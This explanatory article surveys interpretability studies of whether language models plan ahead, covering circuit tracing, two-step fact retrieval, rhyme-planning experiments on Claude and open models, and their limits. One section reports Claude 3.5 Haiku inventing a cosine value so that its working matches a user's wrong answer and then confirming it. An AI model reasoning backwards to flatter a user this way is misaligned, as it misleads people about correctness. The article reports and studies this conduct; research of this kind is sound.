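# Anthropic's interpretability evidence that language models plan ahead

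## How circuit tracing works, shown on a two-step question

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published two papers on what happens inside a language model between reading a prompt and producing a word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for following that computation step by step. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. When the model writes a rhyming couplet, candidate rhyme words are often active inside it before the second line begins, which the researchers had not expected. How strong this evidence is depends on what the method detects and how its users check what they find. Both are easiest to see in a simpler example from the same paper, a question about the capital of Texas.

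The question of planning arises because of how language models learn and write. A model processes text as tokens, which are words, word fragments or single characters. In training, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text and adjust its internal numbers so that, at each position, it assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next. This task is called next-token prediction. Companies then train the model further to behave as an assistant, but it still writes one token at a time. Each run of the network over the text so far, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

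Although nothing in this loop requires a plan, a language model may still look more than one word ahead. To predict the next word well, it may have to work out facts that appear nowhere in the text or anticipate where a sentence is going. The training procedure doesn't specify how the network does this, so researchers have to look inside it to find out.

### From neurons to features

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the usual design for language models. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so the numbers at "is" can reflect that "Dallas" appeared earlier in the sentence. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately, using many neurons. Both parts add their results to a running total at each position, called the residual stream. After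 the last layer, the total at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token. The numbers the model computes along the way are called activations.

A single neuron often fires on several unrelated subjects, which makes it hard to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs using more readable units called features. Training also penalises the transcoder for having many features active at once, so only about a hundred are active at any one token position. A feature that fires so rarely tends to fire on one recognisable thing, such as Texas. Researchers label each feature by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly.

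"Cross-layer" refers to where a feature can write. It reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP output at that layer and at every later one. For layer *n* the reconstruction is

*ŷ*(*n*) = *W*(1→*n*) *a*(1) + *W*(2→*n*) *a*(2) + … + *W*(*n*→*n*) *a*(*n*)

where *a*(*k*) is the list of feature activations at layer *k* and *W*(*k*→*n*) holds the learned weights with which those features write to layer *n*. The transcoder that Lindsey and colleagues used for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features across all layers.

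### From features to a graph

The researchers build a replacement model by substituting the features for the MLP neurons. Run by itself, it is a rough copy of the original, because small errors at one layer feed into the next and grow. For a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement gave the same top next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The team used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy guesses did not inflate the figure.

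For any single prompt, though, the researchers can close the gap. They run the original model, measure how far off the transcoder's reconstruction is at each layer and position, and add the difference back in. Each correction is called an error node, a block of numbers that nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which record which positions drew on which others, and hold these fixed along with some scaling factors. The patched copy then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere. The patched copy can also reach the right output through a different computation from the original's.

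Holding attention fixed has a mathematical benefit. The direct influence of one feature on another becomes linear, so a single number describes it:

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*)

Here *a*(*s*) is the activation of the source feature and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the total weight of the linear paths from source to target. The contributions arriving at a feature add up to its input. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between features, prompt tokens, error nodes and possible outputs. The graph records what information attention carried from one position to another, but not why the model attended to those positions.

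A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A pruning algorithm removes the nodes that matter little to the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph accounts for. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows remain. Researchers then group by hand the features that have related meanings and play similar roles, and draw a diagram of the groups. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that these diagrams are subjective simplifications. Understanding the circuits takes a few hours even for a prompt of a few dozen words, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

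The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers increase or decrease the activity of a group of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku while it runs, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. They fixed their labels and groupings before measuring any of these effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending after seeing this sentence or a similar one during training, and the output would be the same in both cases.

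In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. The word "capital" activates a group of features that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "say a capital" because it makes the names of capitals more likely. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together activate "say Austin", which raises the probability of the word "Austin". The graph therefore shows both steps, although the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. It also shows a shortcut, with direct positive connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skip the state. Lindsey and colleagues found similar parallel routes to the same answer in almost every prompt they examined.

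The researchers then inhibited each group in the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal value. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital", while "Texas" barely changed. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

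The changes in the model's answers are stronger evidence here than the effects on other features. The intervention clamps activations up to a chosen layer, so any effects on features before that layer agree with the graph by construction. Lindsey and colleagues note this and treat the output as the most important check.

For the most telling test, the researchers first traced a second prompt, with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found a matching graph that ran through "California" to "Sacramento". When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" features from the other prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

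The swap is better evidence than the graph, which describes the replacement model and could be wrong about the original. It is also better than inhibition. Suppressing a group of features can disrupt an answer in many ways, so a wrong answer reveals little about what the group was doing. The swap should produce one particular answer out of fifty state capitals, and the model gave that answer even though the prompt still contained "Dallas". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin cannot produce Sacramento, so some later part of the computation must take whichever state it receives and supply that state's capital.

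The swap doesn't show how much the model's usual answer depends on the Texas features and how much on the shortcut. The researchers also chose how strongly to inject the new features, and they sometimes had to inject them more strongly for places that are not US states, perhaps because such features fit less naturally into this circuit. The experiment does show that, for this prompt, the model works out an unstated fact and uses it within one forward pass, rather than merely reciting a stored sentence ending. It doesn't show planning, because "Austin" is the very next word and the model need not look past it.

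### The same steps in other models

Researchers have also found this two-step pattern in a Google model, so the evidence doesn't rest on one example in one company's private model. In May 2025 Anthropic released its tracing software for models whose weights anyone can download (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and outside groups soon tried the Dallas question. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, reported that Google's Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker model, activated "Texas" features first and "say Austin" features afterwards. It too had shortcut paths running straight from Dallas to Austin.

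Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more independent check without a transcoder. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they traced the question through the ordinary neurons of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their algorithm picked out 257 neurons with a large influence on the answer. They selected 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were especially meaningful, and these fell into six groups that matched the ones from Claude: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They tested the groups by steering, which here meant multiplying the neurons' activations by a chosen factor while the model ran. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering any group except "state" changed the top answer.

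The researchers picked 23 neurons out of 257 by hand, already knowing the earlier paper's categories, so they could have seen what they hoped to see. Another of their results is harder to explain by selection. Across 50 questions of the same type, they rescaled one neuron from the "say a capital" group. In a majority of cases, this alone changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas".

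Their paper also disputes the reason for building replacement models. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B almost perfectly, so neurons described that behaviour as compactly as learned features do. Neurons are also part of the model itself, so a circuit built from them needs no error nodes.

Several groups pursued this idea in late 2026. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the essay's estimate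 that most neurons in one large open model have a single main function comes from preliminary audits. If the hypothesis holds, the cross-layer transcoder may have been unnecessary. The Dallas result would still stand, because the Texas step appears whether researchers use features or neurons.

### How well models combine facts without writing

Many sentences in the training data mention both Dallas and Austin, which is why the shortcut exists. A model that answers this easy question correctly may fail on one about a less familiar pair.

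Researchers who test two-step reasoning by asking questions have to rule out shortcuts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, use questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, and drop those where the person and the answer might have appeared together in training. Balesni and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts they could not have seen before. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one was invented and the other was ordinary knowledge.

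Newer models do much better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) built questions from facts that models already know and required them to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. A two-step question might ask who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 19XX, where XX is the atomic number of rubidium. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

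| Model | Two-step questions correct | Three-step questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question as filler. The filler carries no information about the answer, yet it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step ones. Presumably the extra tokens give the network more positions at which to compute. The Gemini figures are less reliable than the others because the model's hidden reasoning cannot be switched off. Greenblatt had to force an immediate reply and count any response with visible reasoning as wrong, and some reasoning may still have gone undetected.

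Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model from the Dallas experiment, did very poorly on these two-step questions. This result is consistent with the attribution graph but limits what one can infer from it. The model can chain two facts when both are as familiar as a big city's state and that state's capital, but mostly cannot when they are obscure. Familiarity also mattered for Claude Opus 4, though less, with its two-step score rising from 31% to 52% on a subset of better-known facts.

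*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### What the method misses

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even in those the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The researchers describe the cases as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operated on a particular prompt in a particular model. Because the examples were chosen from prompts where the tool worked, they can't show how often the mechanism operates elsewhere.

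Tracing can fail because the error nodes carry so much of the influence that the path can't be followed past them. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that this happened often when they extended the work to other models. They also stress that a graph traces a single prompt. It can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin, but explaining how the model stores and retrieves capitals in general takes many graphs and much further inference.

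It is easy to read too much into such diagrams. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and, using the standard analysis of the time, found brain activity that seemed to respond to human emotions. They describe similar errors in AI research, where several families of methods, including some causal ones, gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights that had learned nothing. They want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives. A neat diagram with sensible labels would not pass that test. The California swap comes much closer, because it compares a two-step mechanism with a memorised answer, and the two predict different words.

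Anthropic's team no longer treats complete explanations of this kind as its main goal. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that over the previous year the team had moved from decomposing models into parts towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar shift a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

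## The rhyming couplet experiments on Claude

The last word of a rhyming couplet has to rhyme with the first line and make sense after the words just before it. Lindsey and colleagues describe two ways a model could manage this. Under pure improvisation, it writes most of the second line without regard to the rhyme, and only at the last word selects something that fits the sentence and also rhymes. Under planning, it selects a possible last word before starting the line, then writes the line to fit that word.

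Anthropic's researchers expected Claude to improvise, since it learned to write by predicting one token at a time. According to Anthropic's summary, they set out to show that the model did not plan, and thought they would find two parallel paths, one for sense and one for rhyme, meeting at the last word. That makes it less likely that they saw a plan because they hoped to see one. Joshua Batson, one of the researchers, sounded less surprised in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*. Batson would have guessed that models think ahead in various contexts, but called the poem the most compelling evidence so far.

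### "Rabbit" and "habit" at the line break

The researchers prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku with "A rhyming couplet:" and a first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a line break. The model chose the most likely token at each step and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers then traced the word "rabbit" back through an attribution graph. An important part of the path ran through the line break, which the model reads as a separate token. The word "it" activates features for rhymes with its sound. These activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line. The rhyme features and the word features both contribute to features at the end of the second line that make the model output "rabbit". The word features appear to be the ordinary ones that also fire when the model reads about rabbits,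 for example, rather than special planning features.

Pure improvisation doesn't predict this, but the graph alone is weak evidence. A line about a carrot might activate "rabbit" features just because of its subject, and they might have no effect on the ending. (The subject wouldn't explain "habit", though.)

The researchers tested whether the features mattered by changing them at the line break and keeping everything else the same, including the opening "His hunger was like a starving". The model normally finished this line with "rabbit" 81% of the time and "habit" 19%. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, "habit" rose to 95% and "rabbit" fell to 2%. "Like a starving habit" makes little sense, so the candidate remaining at the line break must have influenced the ending more than the words just before it did. When they suppressed the features for the rhyming sound, the most common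 endings were "jaguar" and "cobra", which suit a starving animal but don't rhyme. When they replaced those features with ones for an "ee" sound, the most common ending was "chimpanzee", at 42%.

### Where the steering works

To test whether adding a "green" feature makes a model output "green" wherever it is added, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token after another. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. If the feature simply pushed the model towards "green", injecting it should have worked best at the end of the line, right before the model produced the word.

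Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that the location of the intervention matters. An intervention that works at a single position is compatible with improvisation if that position is next to the word it changes, but it is evidence of planning if the position is well before the word and holds features for it. This test used only one poem, as Jacopin also notes, which is thin evidence for the study's most specific claim.

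### Writing towards the planned word

Forward planning is when a model's early representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. For example, a model could store "rabbit" at the line break and not use it until the last word. Backward planning also requires the model to use the planned word to choose the words in between.

For evidence of this, the researchers traced "like", a word in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features were active in its graph, where they promoted features that fire before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and let the model continue from "His hunger was", it wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". If the plan had affected only the last word, "like" would have remained.

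In a broader test, the model wrote the whole second line afresh, 500 times for each intervention at the line break.

| Change at the line break | Most common last words |
|---|---|
| None | "habit" 34%, "it" 34%, "rabbit" 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | "it" 44%, "habit" 26%, "rabbit" 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "it" 30%, no other word above 1% |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | "green" 73%, "sheen" 3%, "red" 2% |
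| Replace the rhyming sound with "ee" | "glee" 14%, "see" 5% |

Without intervention, the model ended only 22% of its lines with "rabbit", so the choice of that word is hardly fixed at the line break. The model seems to have several candidates available, and it often ends on "it" instead, as in "Like a rabbit, he just had to have it". Suppressing "rabbit" nearly eliminated that ending, but it also made "habit" less common. The switch from "rabbit" to "habit" described in Anthropic's summary depends on keeping the opening words fixed.

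The "green" result is more striking because the model wrote new lines that led up to the word, such as "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green", even though "green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it". In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "green" mostly came at the end of the line. If the injected feature had merely made the word more likely, "green" should have appeared at the first place in the line where it fitted. Jacopin saw something like this in small open models, where the injected word usually opened the line.

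The researchers repeated the injection on a random sample of 25 poems, using "rabbit" and "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". One published success ends in "hare" rather than "rabbit". Perhaps the feature stands for the animal as much as for the word, but Lindsey and colleagues don't explain how they scored such cases.

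This sample makes it hard to dismiss the effect as a quirk of the carrot poem. It shows that the model can build a line around a word the researchers place at the line break, but not how often the model places one there by itself. The researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, and they can't tell whether their transcoder missed the features in the other poems or the model sometimes doesn't plan.

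The interventions also take the model far from normal operation. The researchers typically set the "rabbit" features to minus ten times their usual value, and the injected features were several times stronger than normal. A network altered this much may behave in ways it otherwise never would. The "like" graph helps because it comes from an undisturbed run and agrees with what the interventions suggest.

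### Working backwards from a suggested answer

The same paper has a second case of working backwards, in arithmetic. A user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for floor(5 × cos(23423)), where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number, and adds that they worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly, but it writes that cos(23423) is about 0.8, multiplies by 5, gets 4 and confirms the user's answer. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

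The attribution graph traces the "8" in 0.8 to the user's "4" and to the "5" that the model was about to multiply by. The model had divided 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would give the user's suggested answer. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features in this path, and each time "8" became less likely. In three of the five tests, "4" became the most likely digit, as if the model were copying the user's number without dividing it.

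The researchers also varied the answer the user suggested. When the user claimed to have got 1, 2 or 3, the model gave the cosine as 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 respectively and agreed each time. It was right about 3, but only by accident. For comparison, the researchers asked about floor(5 × √0.64), which the model can work out. It computed the square root as 0.8 whatever the user suggested and ended at 4, though sometimes after some odd second-guessing.

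A reader commenting on Anthropic's post about the research on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, suggested that such faked reasoning is a special case of planning ahead. In both cases, an end point determines an earlier step. But the user supplied the end point of the calculation, while the model had to come up with "rabbit" itself in the couplet. The arithmetic is therefore good evidence that the model can choose an intermediate step to suit a later one, but little evidence of whether it sets its own targets. Lindsey and colleagues call the example somewhat artificial. They had a clear guess about what they would find, and they can't explain from their graphs why the model attended to the user's hint.

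### Turning activations into text

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers studied the carrot couplet again with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a different tool. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the tool, which translates an activation into ordinary language. Because the tool doesn't depend on a fixed list of features, it might detect a plan that a transcoder misses.

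A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives a single activation, without the text it came from, and writes a description. The activation reconstructor receives only this description and tries to recreate the activation. The researchers first train the two on summaries written by another Claude model, so that the descriptions start out readable. They then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the verbalizer when its description allows an accurate reconstruction. They measure accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

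FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The autoencoders in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or meaning what a human reader thinks it means, so the two networks could in principle develop a private code. The researchers found little sign of one, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

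A bigger problem is that the verbalizer invents details. At the line break after "grab it," its description had many references to rabbits and carrots and included the word "habit", which fits a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". But it also contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which is not in the prompt. Readers can catch that error by looking at the prompt, but they can't check a false statement about the model's plan the same way. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises reading the descriptions for their themes rather than for single claims, and confirming them by other methods.

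### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

The researchers' own check was to edit the description and see whether the poem changed. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two resulting activations, Δ, gave them a direction in which to steer Claude Opus 4.6. They added it at the line break only:

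*h* → *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where *α* sets the strength. Once *α* reached 0.5, the model stopped ending its lines with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in about equal numbers, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the results were strange, such as a line that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the edit does not give the model a fully coherent new plan. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that an edit containing the word "mouse" may just make "mouse" more likely. The position test on Claude 3.5 Haiku addressed that objection, but the new study has no such test because it steered Opus 4.6's rhyme only at the line break.

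They also tried a cleaner test, replacing the activation at the line break outright with the one reconstructed from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, possibly because the plan matters more at another layer or is spread over several tokens, or because the reconstruction is too inaccurate. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where the earlier study had located the planning, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse". The 2026 paper therefore arguably provides stronger evidence for the original finding, using a method that needs no transcoder, than for the same planning in the newer model.

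Opus 4.6 may also have known the poem already. Anthropic published the couplet in March 2025, and its *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of that model's training data. Without steering, Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with exactly the published line. Two related models could produce the same line independently, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't discuss whether Opus 4.6 had seen it in training. But if the model was recalling the line, "rabbit" at the line break would be a memory of how the poem ends rather than a rhyme it had worked out. The original experiment doesn't have this problem, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is older than the paper. Repeating the test on Opus 4.6 with new, unpublished couplets would help show whether it was recalling the line.

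## Tests for rhyme planning in open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so other researchers can't repeat the couplet experiments on it. The evidence also came from a small number of poems. Several groups have since looked for rhyme planning in open models, whose activations anyone can read and alter. Four studies published between August 2025 and May 2026 reached conclusions ranging from improvisation to planning in every model tested. The results differ partly because the researchers tested different models and counted different things as a plan.

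### What counts as a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say that a model plans only if its early representation of a later word both causes it to write that word (forward planning) and shapes the words leading up to it (backward planning). The planned word must be at least two tokens ahead, so that predicting the next token doesn't count as planning.

Their example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later, which would be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the representation also made the model write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

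Many earlier studies relied on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information out of a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the task requires no planning.

They also tested this on stories, giving models the first sentence and asking for one more that introduced a new animal. Before Llama-3 8B had written anything, a probe could predict fairly well which of four common animals it would choose. The researchers then used activation patching, replacing all the activations at the last token of the prompt with the corresponding ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched, the output switched to that animal less than 10% of the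 time. This doesn't rule out a plan stored at earlier tokens, but the information the probe used at the last token evidently had little effect on the choice of animal.

*Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a decoder can learn to reconstruct a property from other information in the activations, and the probe may have done so here. Some later work therefore treats decoding and steering as separate kinds of evidence. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), for instance, measures what one can decode about future events in a story separately from how steering affects those events.

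### The carrot couplet in a small model

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave the line about the carrot to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into readable features much as a transcoder does. They counted a feature as planning only if it promoted a particular later word. Subtracting the feature at an earlier token also had to change the next word, change at least one word in between and remove the later word from the output.

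Gemma completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No group of features met all the conditions at any point in the line. Features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last word. Other features in the same circuit responded to speech sounds or to the sense of compulsion in "had to grab". Nainani and colleagues conclude that Gemma combined these cues at the end and improvised the rhyme.

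However, they tested only for one particular word, so they would have missed it if the model held only the sound of "grab it" and chose its words to suit that sound. They also report only this one poem in detail.

The same model did appear to plan when writing code. Of 60 short Python tasks it could solve, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and couldn't classify the rest. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature promoting "1" was active several tokens before the model wrote that digit. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket early and never specified what to sort by.

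At least one of the 13 cases looks doubtful. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, the earliest feature that supposedly plans for the "2" in the formula is active at the word "find", near the start of the prompt. The prompt states what to find only after that word, and activations at a token can't depend on later text, so this feature can't hold a plan for the formula. Features at later tokens might, but the criteria seem to allow some false positives.

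### Where the rhyme is stored

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler method so that they could compare many models. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They collected first lines for ten rhyme sounds and averaged each model's activations at the end of the lines for each sound. To steer a model from "-ing" to "-ight", they computed

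*s* = 1.5 × (*h̄*(-ight) − *h̄*(-ing))

where *h̄* is the average activation at a chosen layer and token. They added *s* at that one token while the model read a new first line, then let it write the second line freely. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Most models then produced the new sound about as often as they normally rhymed. Steering at the line break, where Claude's candidate rhymes had appeared, had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

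The last word of the first line is a poor place to look for a plan, because it already has the sound that the model must match. Steering there may have much the same effect as replacing "wing" with "night" in the prompt. A model that improvises would respond the same way as one that plans, since it can look back at the first line when it needs a rhyme. An effect at the line break is more informative because that token has no sound of its own, so the model must have copied the information there and must later use it. But the model may have copied only the sound it had just read, without choosing a word to end on.

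*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared the information a probe could read at the line break with the information the model used. Ma and Rui tested 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained the probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line, which came about eight tokens later on average. In the largest model of each family, the probe did clearly better at the line break than at the first token of the second line. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequency. The larger models therefore seem to gather information about the rhyme at the line break.

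To find out whether the models used it, Ma and Rui took pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in words such as "fright" and "fear". They ran the "fright" prompt but replaced one activation with the one from the "fear" prompt. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activation at the line break made the model rhyme with the other word up to 63% of the time (95% confidence interval: 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the effect was close to zero at every layer.

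Patching all layers at once showed the same pattern. Patching at the line break changed the rhyme 67% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, 1% in Qwen3-32B and 2% in Llama-3.1-70B. Patching at the last word of the first line changed it 85%, 76% and 75% of the time, respectively. The Qwen and Llama models apparently rely on the rhyming word itself and make little use of the information at the line break, although a probe can read it.

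In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. Patching only the rhyme information that passed through those five heads had about 90% of the effect of patching the whole activation. They used only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate ranged from 40% to 90% across the pairs. But Maar and colleagues had singled out the same model with a different method and far more poems, so the result is probably not due to the choice of prompts.

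Research on smaller models shows how easily the planning site can be misidentified. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) at first reported that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B had the same planning site as Claude. A July 2026 correction explains that the intervention had worked at the last token before the rhyme and had no effect at the line break. In the later study that also tested where steering works, Jacopin patched the line break in Gemma 2 2B, using pairs of four-line poems that differed up to that point only in the last word of the third line. The model adopted the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching.

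Jacopin considers improvisation the simplest explanation but doesn't claim to have refuted planning, which may appear only in larger models. The patch also left the third line's last word unchanged. A model that gets its rhyme from that word would keep the original sound whether or not it planned the rest of the line.

### Whether the words in between lead to the rhyme

A model that plans backward from a rhyme should write a line that makes that rhyme likely. Maar and colleagues tested this by removing the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asking the model to finish what was left. In one example, the first line ended in "brick" and the model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If "And stood for years, enduring every" led towards an "-ick" ending, the model should often have supplied one without seeing "brick".

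Every model did this more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often unrelated rhyme sounds came up. When they had steered the model to a different sound while it wrote the line, the remaining words usually favoured the new sound about as strongly. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

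That conclusion seems too strong if planning means choosing an ending before starting the line. The test removes only the last word, so a model could pass by choosing its rhyme two or three words before the end. After "bathed in a golden", "light" is an obvious choice. The poem's subject may also suggest the rhyme, since a line about the night may well end in "light" without any plan. The steering results partly address this objection because the first lines didn't change, but an average over "-ight" lines may encode some of their subject matter as well as their sound.

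Hanna and Ameisen traced how Qwen-3 models complete couplets and found that much of the computation for the rhyme happens late in the second line. The larger models show little sign of planning when they begin that line. Near its end, features that detect the approaching end of a line make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. Maar and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma2 9B, where two attention heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affect the output only towards the end of the second line.

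Hanna and Ameisen then changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line. The larger Qwen models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter model normally rhymes about 60% of the time. The researchers count this as forward planning, although the objection about reading the prompt applies here too.

To test for backward planning, the researchers compared the words the model wrote with and without steering. They removed the last word from both versions and steered the model towards the new rhyme each time. If the steered words had led up to that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after them, but it produced the rhyme about equally often after both versions. Steering had changed the middle of the line in the larger models, but the change didn't make the new rhyme more likely.

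Both teams tested Qwen3 14B, so the choice of models can't fully explain their disagreement. Maar and colleagues hid the first line, so only the words between that line and the rhyme could point to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, which gave the model a strong cue regardless of the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen's test could therefore miss weak preparation for the rhyme, while Maar and colleagues' test could detect preparation that began very late.

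| Study | Models | What the test required | Verdict on rhymes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | A feature for a later word changes the words before it | Improvisation |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Steering changes the rhyme, and the words before it favour the new sound | Planning in all models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | Steering changes the rhyme, and the new words in between make it likelier | Forward planning in larger models, little backward planning |
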